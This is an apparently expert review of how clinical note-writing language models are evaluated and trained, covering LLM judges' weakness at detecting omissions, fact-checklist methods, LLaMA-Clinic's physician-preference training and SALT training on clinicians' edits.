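Developers increasingly use an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to assess summaries in place of a human rater. Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges notice omissions. They listed the facts in each consultation, corrected the notes to match, and then made copies with one error each. In the main test, 293 copies were missing a fact and 202 contained an added or altered one. They compared eight versions of a judge, all based on the same GPT-family model. The versions differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times.

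The main measure was *paired discrimination*, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed copy below the clean note, with ties counting half. Random guessing would score 0.50. The eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Telling the judge to look for missing information helped only a little, as the four versions with this instruction scored 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions.

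The judge's task is harder still in real use, because there is no clean copy to compare the note with. The versions of the judge that looked for gaps and gave a yes-or-no verdict flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the flawless ones. Fox and colleagues think this happens because a missing fact leaves no text for the judge to compare with the source. The physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues also had no text to check for a missing fact, but they may know from experience what a reply should contain.

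Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest in the result. The lead author works at Composo, which uses an LLM judge in its product, and the paper presents methods that outperform ordinary judges. The company's existing judge did poorly on omissions, though, scoring 0.52 compared with 0.89 on other errors. The main tests also did not let the judges reason before answering. When allowed to reason at length, a simple judge improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the omissions. A Gemini model showed the same gap with two of the eight prompts, scoring 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions and more than 0.95 on other errors.

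Given these results, an LLM judge that screens clinicians' labels would catch many pairs in which the winning note contains an unsupported statement but miss most pairs in which it lacks a fact. Training on the screened pairs would therefore penalise a model for adding doubtful facts but usually not for leaving out important ones, so the model's safest policy would be to write less.

### How the question decides the winner

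Which note wins can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) had a general model, Llama-3.3-70B, and a medical model, Med42-v2-70B, summarise the same 200 hospital admissions. A language model then compared the summaries on five questions, without being told which model wrote which. Three of the questions are shown here, and the first two use the physician's original discharge summary as the reference.

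| Question | Llama better | Med42 better | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which summary leaves out fewer facts that the notes support and the physician included? | 48 | 98 | 54 |
| Which adds fewer facts that the notes support but the physician left out? | 159 | 21 | 20 |
| Which is clinically better overall? | 77 | 86 | 37 |

In 135 admissions, the evaluator had a clear preference on both of the first two questions. In 102 of these (75.6%), it preferred one model on omissions and the other on additions. This is probably mainly because Med42 wrote more facts, about 11,900 in total compared with Llama's 10,400. A summary with more facts tends to omit fewer and add more. The models nearly tied on the overall question, which hides the clear differences on omissions and additions, as the total score did in the Dutch study.

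Dua and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and do not treat it as clinical validation. No clinician answered the questions, and a language model may not judge omissions well. But clinicians would face the same trade-off if the instructions asked only which note was "better". Asking "Which note would you rather have if you were taking over this patient's care?" would at least have them all judge the notes for the same reader.

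### Listing the facts first

The best-supported remedy is to list the facts in the source before anyone looks at the note, then check whether the note contains each one. Each omission then becomes a specific item to look up, much like an unsupported statement. Human raters can do this with the checklists by Savkov and colleagues.

Fox and colleagues automated the procedure. One language model extracted about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note, and another marked each fact as present or absent. This raised paired discrimination on omissions to 0.79, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the best ordinary judge on the same pairs. An ordinary judge given a similar list in its prompt, but still asked for a single score, showed only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from asking for a separate verdict on each fact.

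Averaging these verdicts would lose much of their benefit. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. Fox and colleagues did better by flagging any note that lacked a fact graded as critical. At the same rate of false alarms, this caught 20.6% of the incomplete notes, compared with 7.6% for averaging.

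Even the better rule misses most omissions. On the full set, it caught 24.6% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told the judge to list and check the facts itself, with plenty of room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The prompt cost about a tenth as much for a single note, but it did not identify the missing fact. Neither method worked well for facts that appeared twice. When the allergy was missing from the history but still mentioned in the plan, the rule never flagged the note and the single prompt rarely did.

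These rates are disappointing for a developer who wants to clean up training data. Suppose 300 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. The rule would flag about 74 of them and 19 of the complete notes. Removing all the flagged notes would lower the share of incomplete notes from 30% to 25%. Using the single prompt instead would lower it to 22%. The flags are more useful to a human rater, who can check in a few seconds whether a flagged note really omits the allergy.

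The list should come from the source, not from a summary a clinician has already written. Dua and colleagues extracted 33,522 facts from physicians' discharge summaries and found that the notes given to the models supported only 18.8% of them. Much of the rest may come from conversations with patients or decisions on the day of discharge. Penalising a model for leaving out facts it never saw could teach it to invent them. Clinicians' notes can also omit facts that are in the source. Fox and colleagues compared doctors' notes on 53 mock consultations with the transcripts and found an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note, most commonly missing facts.

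### Choosing facts from a long record

A consultation may contain a few dozen important facts, but a hospital record contains far too much to list. The admissions studied by Lin and colleagues averaged about 580 sentences each, most of which do not belong in a summary. Their system, OmitEHR, learns which sentences to include based on clinicians' past decisions. For 5,000 admissions to one hospital, the team had GPT-5-mini label every sentence in the notes by whether the clinician's brief hospital course reflected it. They then trained a smaller model to predict these labels from the notes alone.

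For a new admission, the smaller model ranks the sentences by how likely a clinician would be to include them. A language model checks the top 100 against the summary and reports the ones the summary doesn't reflect. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

Two clinicians reviewed each system's ten highest-ranked suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, without knowing which system had found them. At least one clinician considered 56.4% of OmitEHR's suggestions clinically meaningful, compared with 33.2% for a system that used GPT-5-mini to judge the importance of every sentence. That is 5.6 omissions per summary for OmitEHR and 3.3 for the other system. Both clinicians confirmed at least one of OmitEHR's suggestions in 24 of the 25 summaries.

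The clinicians often disagreed, however, and both confirmed only 28.4% of OmitEHR's suggestions. Each suggestion came with a short explanation by a language model, which may have made the omission seem more important. The clinicians saw no deliberately unimportant suggestions, so it is unclear how readily they would have confirmed those. The study also does not show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because the clinicians would have had to read every record in full to find out.

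OmitEHR learns from past summaries written by clinicians at one hospital, so it can also learn their omissions. If they habitually forgot to mention pending blood tests, the system would rank such tests low and rarely report them as missing. A developer could reduce this risk by adding a short list of facts that every summary must contain if they are in the record, such as allergies, stopped medicines and planned tests.

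A model can also list the facts before it writes the note. *FactsR* (Hansen, Krogsbøll and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Corti built and sells. It extracts facts during the consultation and later writes the note from them. Without help from a clinician, this raised completeness only from 0.802 to 0.814 out of 1. With simulated corrections, completeness reached 0.931. But the corrections came from the doctor's own note, and Corti measured completeness against that same note, so an improvement was almost guaranteed. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge this circularity.

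### Grading omissions and scoring completeness separately

If a list of facts has no severity grades, omitting an allergy counts the same as omitting a remark about the weather. The PDSQI-9 distinguishes two grades of omission, and Fox and colleagues used three: critical, supporting and peripheral. When they had two language models grade the same details without detailed criteria, the models hardly agreed (a kappa of 0.18). With written criteria, two models reached 0.66. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and details, but it suggests that the criteria matter a great deal.

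Clinicians can still disagree with the automated method about which facts are critical. A physician on the team reviewed ten facts that the method had graded as critical. Without seeing the grades, the physician called only one critical. After a second look with more context, that number rose to six, although the physician considered all ten clinically relevant. Lowering the threshold to count supporting facts as well is not a good alternative, because good notes often leave such facts out on purpose. With that change, the rule caught 59.0% of the incomplete notes but wrongly flagged 35.7% of the complete ones.

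Completeness also needs its own score. This would reveal a loss like the one in the Dutch study, but only if the raters read the source. Otherwise, the score will mostly reflect how thorough a note sounds. Developers should not simply give completeness more weight in a total score, because a model could then earn points by copying everything from the record, and a GP would have to search three pages for the planned kidney test.

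A fixed order of priority avoids both problems. A note that omits a critical fact loses to one that includes them all, even if the incomplete note reads better. If both notes include every critical fact, the one with fewer unsupported statements wins. Conciseness and style decide only between notes that are otherwise equal. A critical unsupported statement, such as a dose ten times too high, should disqualify a note just as a critical omission does. In the penicillin example, the clumsy note would win once one rater had confirmed that the polished note omitted the allergy, even if the other two raters preferred the polished note.

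If both notes omit the patient's allergy, neither should be marked as preferred. A clinician can add the allergy to the better note, and the corrected version is then preferred over the uncorrected one in a new pair. The two differ only in the missing fact, so neither length nor polish can explain much of the preference.

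## Training on clinicians' choices between notes

LLaMA-Clinic writes clinic notes from transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients. Wang and colleagues trained it in a similar way, by having physicians choose the best of several notes and then correct it. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2025), first released as a preprint in 2024, still appears to be the fullest public account of training a note-writing model on physicians' choices. The underlying model, LLaMA-2-13B, dates from 2023, so LLaMA-Clinic's scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But a developer with a newer model would still have to decide which notes to show physicians, what to ask them and how many of their hours to pay for.

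### The stages before physician feedback

Many hospitals don't want to send patients' data to an outside company, so the team wanted a model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. They trained it in four stages.

| Stage | Material | Source of the training signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continued pretraining | Brief hospital courses, 0.2 billion tokens | Text by hospital clinicians |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Half of 1,358 conversations | Example notes by Gemini 1.0 Pro |
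| AI feedback, three rounds | The other half | Gemini's note, always preferred to the model's own |
| Physician feedback, two rounds | 147 conversations | Choices and corrections by three internists |

*Continued pretraining* gives a model more text to predict, without any instructions to follow. At first it lowered the model's ROUGE-1 score, which measures the overlap of single words between a note and a reference note from 0 to 1. For the "Assessment and Plan", the score of the model the team eventually chose fell from 0.45 to 0.12. The later stages reversed the drop, but a version that had skipped continued pretraining ended up with the highest score for the "Subjective" part. Continued pretraining also needed more computing than all the other stages combined, so a developer could reasonably leave it out.

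Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote example notes for supervised fine-tuning in the format the physicians had agreed on. It also generated most of the conversations, turning sample notes into 1,291 conversations and then writing new notes from those. The team considered having physicians edit the examples first, but Gemini's notes seemed good enough and editing would have taken too long.

In the AI feedback stage, the team used Gemini's note on each conversation as the preferred one and the model's own note as the rejected one, without comparing the two. They checked by hand in each round that Gemini's notes were generally better, but individual pairs could still have the wrong label. For example, if Gemini's note left out a planned blood test that the model's note mentioned, training would still push the model towards Gemini's version.

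ROUGE-1 for the "Assessment and Plan" rose from 0.31 to 0.52 in this stage. However, Gemini generated the reference notes, so the score would have risen even if the model had copied Gemini's faults. Training was unstable at first. In one early run, a smaller model's score for the "Subjective" part fell from 0.35 to 0.03 in one round and rose to 0.45 in the next. Changing the weights less at each step and making only one pass through the data per round solved this.

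### How the physicians chose

Three internists then took over from Gemini. For each of the 147 conversations, the model wrote three versions of the "Subjective" part and three of the "Assessment and Plan". An internist read the conversation, then picked the most and least preferred versions of each part. The internists were also asked to make small improvements to the preferred version, such as correcting a wrong fact. The team trained the model on these choices with DPO, had the updated model write new notes, and repeated the procedure once.

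With one verdict per part, the two rounds would yield 588 preference pairs. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 110 times as many judgements for their summaries of Reddit posts. To compensate for having so few clinician preferences, the team made three passes through the data in each round.

A physician who picks the best and worst of three notes has ranked all three, because the remaining note must lie in between. A developer could therefore get two more pairs from the same choices, best against middle and middle against worst, without taking more of the physician's time. These pairs would be noisier because the notes are closer in quality, but they would also show the model finer differences.

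The corrections make the pairs harder to interpret. Suppose the best of three notes mentions the planned kidney test but wrongly gives a dry cough as the reason for stopping ramipril. The internist deletes the cough, and the model is then trained to prefer the corrected note to the worst of the three, which may differ from it in length, order and a dozen facts. This does discourage the false statement, but the signal is mixed with every other difference between the two notes. Pairing the same note before and after the correction would have isolated that signal.

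### Why the notes came from the model in training

Machine learning researchers call training *on-policy* if the judged texts come from the current version of the model in training. If physicians had instead compared notes by several existing models, their labels would mostly concern mistakes that other models make, although collecting all the labels at once would have been easier. If another model tends to invent a smoking history and LLaMA-Clinic tends to omit follow-up tests, a thousand labels against invented smoking histories would do little to correct the omissions.

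The reason is that training can lower the DPO loss by making a rejected note 20 times less likely. Doctors will see no difference if the model would practically never have written that note, but if the model has just written it, the same change removes a mistake it was likely to repeat. Wang and colleagues also cite Guo and colleagues (2024), who found that fresh feedback on the current model's output clearly outperformed DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

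By this standard, the AI feedback stage was only half on-policy, since Gemini wrote every preferred note. The physician stage came closer to being on-policy, though the corrected notes were not entirely the model's own. The paper also calls the physician stage "online", which it defines as labelling and training in real time. Its two rounds only roughly approximated this, because the model kept changing within each round while the labels still applied to the notes it had written at the start.

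Drawing several notes from one model only helps if the notes differ. The *temperature* controls how much they do. If the model gives the possible next tokens the probabilities $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ it picks token $i$ with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

In the first round, the team generated all three notes at a temperature of 0.6. In the second, they generated one note at each of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Lower temperatures make the model choose the more likely words more often. For example, if one word has a probability of 80% at a temperature of 1 and the only alternative has 20%, the more likely word's probability rises to 91% at 0.6, 97% at 0.4 and 99.9% at 0.2.

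The team noticed that physicians tended to prefer notes written at lower temperatures, which makes the second-round labels less useful than they look. If the note at 0.2 often beats the note at 0.6, the model partly learns to favour its most likely words, and lowering the temperature after training would have the same effect. Using one temperature for all three notes would avoid this problem, but it should be high enough for the notes to differ in content, because an internist who gets three nearly identical notes can only choose by wording.

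### What the labelling criteria reward

The internists had instructions to ignore medical errors in a note if the conversation contained the same errors. If the doctor names an outdated drug, the note should name it too. This is a sensible rule for a model that records visits, since a note that silently corrects the doctor would be false. It also means that the model does not learn any medicine from the labels.

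The internists based their choices on three criteria. The first, *clinical readiness*, covers both whether the note is "ready for clinical use" and whether it captures "important information." A polished note that omits an allergy looks ready but fails to capture something important, and the instructions don't specify which matters more. Completeness is not a separate criterion, so an omission counts only as part of readiness.

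For *correctness*, the question was whether the note includes "less false information". A short note has an advantage because it contains fewer statements. If one statement in twenty is false, a note with 20 statements contains one false statement on average and a note with 10 contains 0.5, although both are equally reliable. An internist who applied this criterion strictly would therefore teach the model to write less, and only the second half of the readiness question would counteract this.

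*Adherence to format* covers the headings and whether each medical problem has its own assessment and plan. A rater can judge this without reading the conversation, which makes it tempting to rely on in a long session. Format probably decided few choices here, because the model had already spent two stages learning it from Gemini. In a project without those stages, it would be better to check the format with software and leave it out of the physicians' instructions.

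Finally, the internists were asked to consider which note would be most and least helpful to them personally. A shared format limits how much their tastes can differ, but the internists still came from the same small group. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the format reflects a consensus within one organisation and may not suit, for example, orthopaedic surgeons.

### The blinded test

For the test, the same three internists wrote notes in the agreed format on 40 further conversations. Four other physicians, who had not labelled any notes, then scored the internists' notes along with those by LLaMA-Clinic and Gemini. They read each conversation first and saw the three notes in random order. The team had standardised the notes' spacing, capital letters and style. Length was also a poor clue to who had written a note, since the median was 118 words for the physicians and 128 for each model.

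In 92.8% of individual evaluations, LLaMA-Clinic's notes were rated "acceptable" or better, but an "acceptable" note still has minor faults. On the five-point scale for accuracy, "acceptable" means that the note contains some minor content that is wrong, made up or unrelated to the conversation. For completeness, it means that a minor piece of clinical information is missing.

LLaMA-Clinic and the physicians tied on readiness for the "Assessment and Plan", at 4.2 out of 5. The model scored slightly higher for completeness (4.2 against 4.1) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.2 against 4.3). The team did not test the differences for statistical significance. An earlier version of the preprint, with three evaluators instead of four, reported 90.4% and a slight lead for the model on readiness. That lead is gone in the published version, so a difference of 0.1 means very little here.

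The evaluators' agreement was 0.80 to 0.82 on Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 for graded scores. The team's weights count scores one point apart as 94% agreement, and most notes got high scores, so the evaluators probably disagreed about individual notes more often than these figures suggest.

Gemini, the teacher model, got the highest scores on all three criteria, so training on the physicians' labels did not make LLaMA-Clinic outperform it. The main argument for LLaMA-Clinic was that a hospital could run it itself, at lower cost. At May 2024 prices, the team estimated that a million notes would cost $800 with LLaMA-Clinic and $3,000 with Gemini.

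One of the physicians also assessed the potential for harm in notes that he had not given full marks for accuracy and completeness. He found none in 31 such notes by LLaMA-Clinic and 39 by physicians, but judged that one of Gemini's 22 could have caused mild to moderate harm. One case judged by one rater proves little, but it shows that the model with the best average score can still write the note with the most potential for harm.

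### Whether physicians tolerate small errors

Wang and colleagues suggest that the tie on readiness may have arisen because physicians accept minor inaccuracies if a note needs less editing. This is plausible, and it would be important for training, because a model that learned from such physicians would sacrifice some accuracy to reduce editing.

The test provides hardly any evidence for this, though. Evaluators were told that a note ready for use might be the one that needs the fewest edits, "even if it contains some minor error", so those who forgave small errors were doing what the instructions suggested. The model's notes were also rated slightly more complete, which could have made up for their lower accuracy even if evaluators had no special tolerance for errors. And the argument depends on differences of only 0.1 points.

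A direct test would be to give physicians two notes on the same visit. One has a wrong dose that takes two seconds to fix, and the other is correct but so badly ordered that it takes two minutes to fix. If physicians choose the first note and then fix the dose, their tolerance of the error does no harm. If they choose it and overlook the dose, training on their preference rewards a dangerous note. The experiment with drafted replies to patients, in which physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, suggests that this would happen fairly often.

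### What the physicians' labels added

The scores can't be used to work out how much the physician stage improved the model, because the test included only the finished LLaMA-Clinic, not the version from just before the physicians' labels. The earlier version would quite possibly have scored nearly as well. A physician on the team had already found its "Subjective" sections nearly indistinguishable from clinicians' notes, but thought that the "Assessment and Plan" could reflect medical reasoning more accurately and concisely. The final model tied with the physicians on that part, which is encouraging, but there is no earlier score to compare it with.

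The remaining evidence is the internists' impressions. Two of the three noticed a significant improvement after the first round of DPO, with fewer unsupported statements. If they formed this impression while labelling the second round, sampling temperature is an obvious alternative explanation, because two of the three notes per conversation now came from lower temperatures than before, and physicians preferred such notes anyway.

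The evaluators could have measured the effect of the physician stage by scoring a fourth note on each conversation, written at the same temperature by the model as it stood before that stage. With 40 conversations, two parts per note and four evaluators, this would have added only 320 sets of scores to the existing 960. A fifth note, by a model trained with two extra rounds of Gemini's feedback instead of the physicians', would show whether the improvement required physicians or just more training. A third comparison would use the corrected notes as ordinary examples for supervised fine-tuning. If that worked equally well, the physicians' choices would have contributed nothing beyond their corrections.

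Wang and colleagues used clinicians' labels but had no control group trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. Savage and colleagues compared DPO with such a control, but their preference pairs came from language models.

There is some evidence that physicians' choices contain information that a language model's do not. Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.0 to predict which of the three notes a physician had preferred. It was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Either the internists valued something that Gemini missed, or the notes were so similar that the choice was partly arbitrary. Having two internists label the same notes would help to distinguish these explanations. If they chose the same note 80% of the time, Gemini would be missing a standard the internists shared, but if they agreed only about 45% of the time, there would be little for Gemini to predict or for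 LLaMA-Clinic to learn.

Wang and colleagues published the physicians' feedback, so other researchers could run some of these comparisons with a newer model. The old notes would be off-policy, meaning the newer model did not write them, and this would put the physicians' labels at a disadvantage.

### The cost in physicians' hours

Physician labelling took more hours than any of the computing, though the labelling hours are the physicians' own estimates and the computing hours leave out failed runs and the search for good settings. Physician time still limited the project more than hardware did. Wang and colleagues stopped after two rounds partly because labelling took so long, and the shortage of physicians also kept them from trying more training settings.

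As a rough estimate using an invented but realistic time, suppose an internist needs 12 minutes to read a conversation, compare six short texts and correct the two best. Two rounds of 147 conversations would then take about 59 hours and cost about $7,000 at $120 an hour, or $12 per preference pair. This is a good price because the internist gives two verdicts after reading the conversation once. At this rate, one physician would still need more than three years of full-time work to collect as many pairs as Stiennon and colleagues did. If all three internists judged every note so that the team could measure agreement, the cost would triple.

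Physicians would need far more time to judge summaries of hospital stays. The team cut the instructions and the conversation to 3,000 tokens for supervised fine-tuning, while a hospital record can contain hundreds of notes. Physicians would spend most of their time reading the record, so it would make sense to ask them for more judgements per record instead of having them label more records.

Preference labels also become less useful as the model changes. After one round of training, the model makes somewhat different mistakes, and if a hospital switches to a newer base model, the old pairs may show mistakes that the new model never made. The physicians' corrected notes should stay useful for longer, because an accurate and complete note is a good example for any model.

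## Training on clinicians' corrections

The three internists labelled notes for LLaMA-Clinic only to train it, and they ran short of time. Doctors who use an AI scribe already correct its drafts before signing them, so a developer can collect these corrections with little extra effort. A correction also shows which words were wrong, and a single word can matter a great deal. In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) describe two consultations for which their model drafted only "chest pain". After editing, one note read "Confirms chest pain" and the other "Denies chest pain".

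Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj's method, SALT (sequence alignment (un)likelihood training), appears to be the first to train a note-writing model on edits from daily clinical work. Schloss and Selvaraj worked at Abridge, which makes an AI scribe, and Yao was an intern there.

### How SALT treats each word

SALT first identifies which words the editor changed. Abridge's editing screen did not record keystrokes, so the team lined up each draft with its edited version using the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to compare protein sequences. In the paper's example, the draft is "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the edited version is "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The algorithm matches "patient" and "aspirin". It treats "takes", "one" and "daily" as deleted or replaced, and "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take" as added.

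Training should make the deleted words less likely and the kept and added words more likely. If $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to a word, based on the source and the preceding words of the same text, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SALT}} = -\sum_{t \in K} \log p_t \;-\; \sum_{t \in D} \log(1-p_t) \;-\; \sum_{t \in E} \log p_t$$

Here $K$ contains the words kept from the draft, $D$ the words deleted from it, and $E$ all the words of the edited version. The formula omits the weights that a developer can put on each group. The first and last sums use the *likelihood loss*, as in supervised fine-tuning. The middle sum is the *unlikelihood loss*, which grows as the model gives a higher probability to a word that the editor removed. The table applies the formula to the aspirin example with invented probabilities.

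| Text | Word | Status | $p_t$ | Loss | Effect of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | patient | kept | 0.50 | 0.69 | more likely |
| Draft | takes | deleted | 0.80 | 1.61 | less likely |
| Draft | one | deleted | 0.30 | 0.36 | less likely |
| Draft | aspirin | kept | 0.60 | 0.51 | more likely |
| Draft | daily | deleted | 0.90 | 2.30 | less likely |
| Edited | patient | kept | 0.50 | 0.69 | more likely |
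| Edited | doesn't | added | 0.05 | 3.00 | more likely |
| Edited | want | added | 0.20 | 1.61 | more likely |
| Edited | to | added | 0.95 | 0.05 | more likely |
| Edited | take | added | 0.60 | 0.51 | more likely |
| Edited | aspirin | kept | 0.70 | 0.36 | more likely |

The loss is largest for "daily", which the model gave a high probability and the editor removed, and for "doesn't", which the model gave a low probability. But SALT compares words rather than meanings, so it rewards "aspirin" after "patient takes one", although this continues a false sentence. That does little harm if the penalty on "takes" stops the model from starting the sentence. Heavy rewriting is a bigger problem because, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, the alignment can then penalise or reward the wrong words.

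The formula above follows the paper's stated aims, which differ from its printed equations. In the preprint, the equation for the edited version applies the unlikelihood loss to added words, which would discourage the model from writing them. This is probably a misprint, since the paper also reports that giving these words more weight made the model write more of them. The preprint also uses the letter C for both "correspondence" (a match) and "changed". *SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by an overlapping team, applies the likelihood loss to added words, but the sign of its penalty on deleted words appears to be reversed. Implementing the stated aims is therefore safer than copying either paper's printed formula.

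### What training on the edits achieved

The drafts came from T5-small, a very small model that the team had first trained on 52,000 doctor-patient conversations. It summarised a few related utterances at a time, and each summary was usually about 4 to 11 words long. Clinicians and scribes edited these drafts as part of their normal work, without instructions from the researchers. The team collected 215 notes from ten physicians and used 70 for training, ten from each of seven physicians. Those 70 notes provided 1,279 short drafts, each with its edited version.

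Training on new data can make a model worse at what it learned before, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. A common remedy, *replay*, mixes some old data into the new. Yao and colleagues added one old example for every two new ones. In their variant, RSALT, they also had the model draft summaries of the old conversations and treated the human-written summaries as edits of those drafts. The table shows how much single words (ROUGE-1) and medical concepts overlap with the reference text, scored out of 100.

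| Training | Edited notes: words | Edited notes: concepts | Old conversations: words | Old conversations: concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None on edits | – | – | 36.07 | 48.97 |
| Imitation of edited notes | 57.77 | 61.02 | 34.27 | 46.45 |
| SALT | 58.39 | 62.13 | 34.79 | 47.06 |
| Imitation with ordinary replay | 59.57 | 62.52 | 35.55 | 48.25 |
| SALT with ordinary replay | 59.60 | 62.57 | 35.43 | 48.20 |
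| SALT with RSALT | 60.43 | 63.44 | 36.26 | 48.69 |

SALT scored slightly higher than imitation, but their 95% confidence intervals for word overlap on the edited notes intersect. With ordinary replay, the two methods were nearly tied. Replay therefore contributed more than the penalty on deleted words, and only RSALT restored word overlap on the old conversations to its original level.

The original model was not scored against the edited notes because clinicians had made those notes by editing its drafts, which would have given it an unfair advantage. The scores therefore can't show how much the notes improved. They also combine the seven physicians whose edits were in the training data with the other three, so some of the gain may come from the model learning those seven physicians' habits.

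The team also checked whether the model repeated mistakes that editors had already corrected. Compared with imitation, SALT produced 5% fewer of the words that editors had removed, but also 7% fewer of the words they had added. It produced 1% fewer of the medical concepts they had removed and 7% more of those they had added. This suggests that SALT may reduce omissions, but it repeated clinical content that editors had rejected almost as often as imitation did.

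To compare SALT with DPO, Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters), using each draft as the rejected text and its edited version as the preferred one. SALT scored 39.4 for word overlap, imitation 38.1, and DPO 37.9 or 37.2 depending on β. They suspect DPO did worse because it penalises the whole draft, including the words the editor kept.

That explanation is only partly right. Words before the first edit have the same probability in both texts, so they cancel out in the DPO loss. After the first edit, DPO does penalise kept words where they follow the draft's wording. In the aspirin example this is reasonable, because it discourages the rest of a false sentence. But in a long note with one early correction, DPO would penalise many correct words. The experiment tried only two settings on one tiny model, so it is weak evidence about DPO in general.

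GPT-4 ranked four versions of the model on 500 examples from each set. It ranked SALT highest on the users' notes and SALT with RSALT highest on the old conversations. Two medical students ranked the versions on 25 examples from the old conversations and agreed with GPT-4. For privacy reasons, no person rated the new summaries of the users' consultations, so it is not known whether the clinicians who supplied the edits would have preferred the retrained model or corrected its summaries less.

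### Edits written by GPT-4

Privacy rules also make it hard for researchers to obtain real edits. Mishra and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write edits for discharge instructions from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified hospital records. They made preference pairs in two ways. In the first, the GPT model made a good reference summary worse by adding unimportant or unsupported details and removing important facts, and the result was used as the rejected text. In the second, the GPT model tried to improve a weak summary written by a smaller model, and the result was used as the preferred text.

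One doctor and two medical students checked ten samples. The table shows their average verdicts on GPT-4's edits.

| | Spoiling a good summary | Improving a weak summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edits with the intended effect | 54% | 43% |
| Additions with the intended effect | 35% | 52% |
| Deletions with the intended effect | 72% | 12% |
| Raters preferred the edited copy | 7% | 27% |

GPT-4 was good at making summaries worse, mostly because it removed useful facts. These pairs are valuable for training because they penalise omissions directly. GPT-4 did badly when asked to improve summaries, as it rarely found anything worth deleting. Raters usually preferred the original, so many of these pairs had the wrong label.

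The team then trained two models on the pairs, and two medical students compared 50 of the resulting summaries with ones from supervised fine-tuning alone. When trained with GPT-4's spoiled copies, Llama 2 won 74% of comparisons after SALT and 60% after DPO. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 won 72% after SALT and 78% after DPO. With so few summaries, a 60% win rate could easily be due to chance, and the results don't show that either method is better overall. The supposedly improved copies helped GPT-2 but left Llama 2 scoring well below supervised fine-tuning on automatic measures.

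SALT did worst with the copies that GPT-3.5 had spoiled. GPT-2 trained on them won only 44% of comparisons. GPT-3.5 had rewritten much more of each text than GPT-4, and Mishra and colleagues think this made the alignment between the two versions unreliable. Clinicians' edits may suit SALT better, since they changed only about 6% of the text in the Abridge data. On this evidence, though, GPT-4 can't replace clinicians as an editor, because it was much better at damaging summaries than at correcting them.

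### Facts the model never saw

Real edits have their own problem because clinicians know things about the patient that aren't in the model's input. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed edits to "Assessment and Plan" sections that an AI scribe already in use had drafted for 30,000 visits across more than 50 specialties. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one *ungrounded* edit, a clinical change that the model's input does not support. Such a change can be correct, as when the doctor of the woman with pneumonia adds a potassium result that arrived after the model had written its draft. Training on that edit would encourage the model to write plausible potassium results for patients whose results it doesn't have.

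The estimate is rough. Software flagged 57% of the notes. One of the researchers reviewed 20 of those and found that 80% were true cases, which gives 45.6% of all notes. With so few notes checked, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to just over half, or higher if the software missed some.

Several of the researchers worked at Abridge, but they could not publish its users' edits, so they simulated edits to brief hospital courses from MIMIC-III. Three small open models wrote the drafts, and GPT-5.5 edited each one to match the content and style of a clinician's summary of the same stay. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on its edited drafts.

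Training on all the edits made the summaries more like the clinicians' but less accurate, so a developer who checked only similarity would have considered it a success. For one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the overlap of medical concepts with the clinician's text rose from 0.253 to 0.380 out of 1, while its accuracy score on the PDSQI-9 fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5.

The team then undid the ungrounded edits before training. The models kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy, even though Qwen's summaries doubled in length from 109 to 220 words. Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries of ten hospital stays before and after training. After training on all edits, the summaries were less well supported by the records in eight of the ten stays. With the ungrounded edits removed, they were at least as well supported as before training in nine.

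The simulation probably exaggerates the damage from real edits. GPT-5.5 added everything in the clinician's summary that Qwen's draft lacked, which nearly tripled the length of the drafts, whereas a busy doctor would add much less. The experiment did not test SALT, but SALT also rewards added words, so it would presumably have the same problem. Studies of real edits to scribes' notes have mostly described and counted the edits, according to Jeong and colleagues, so there is still little evidence on how best to train with them.

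### Text that nobody changed

SALT treats every word the editor keeps as if the editor had checked it. Suppose a doctor deletes "because of a dry cough" from the summary of the woman with pneumonia but does not notice that the kidney test is missing. SALT penalises the five deleted words and rewards the rest, including ending the note after "She went home on day 5", so the model learns that a summary of this record can stop there. Supervised fine-tuning on the edited note would have the same effect. DPO would teach the model nothing about the test, because neither version mentions it.

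Clinicians can easily miss more omissions than they correct. Suppose 300 of 1,000 drafts leave out an important fact, and clinicians add it to 100 of them, about the rate at which physicians caught errors in drafted replies to patients. Training would then reward the model for including the fact in 100 notes and for leaving it out in 200. The simulated edits can't show how much harm this does, because GPT-5.5 made them with access to the clinician's summary and without time pressure.

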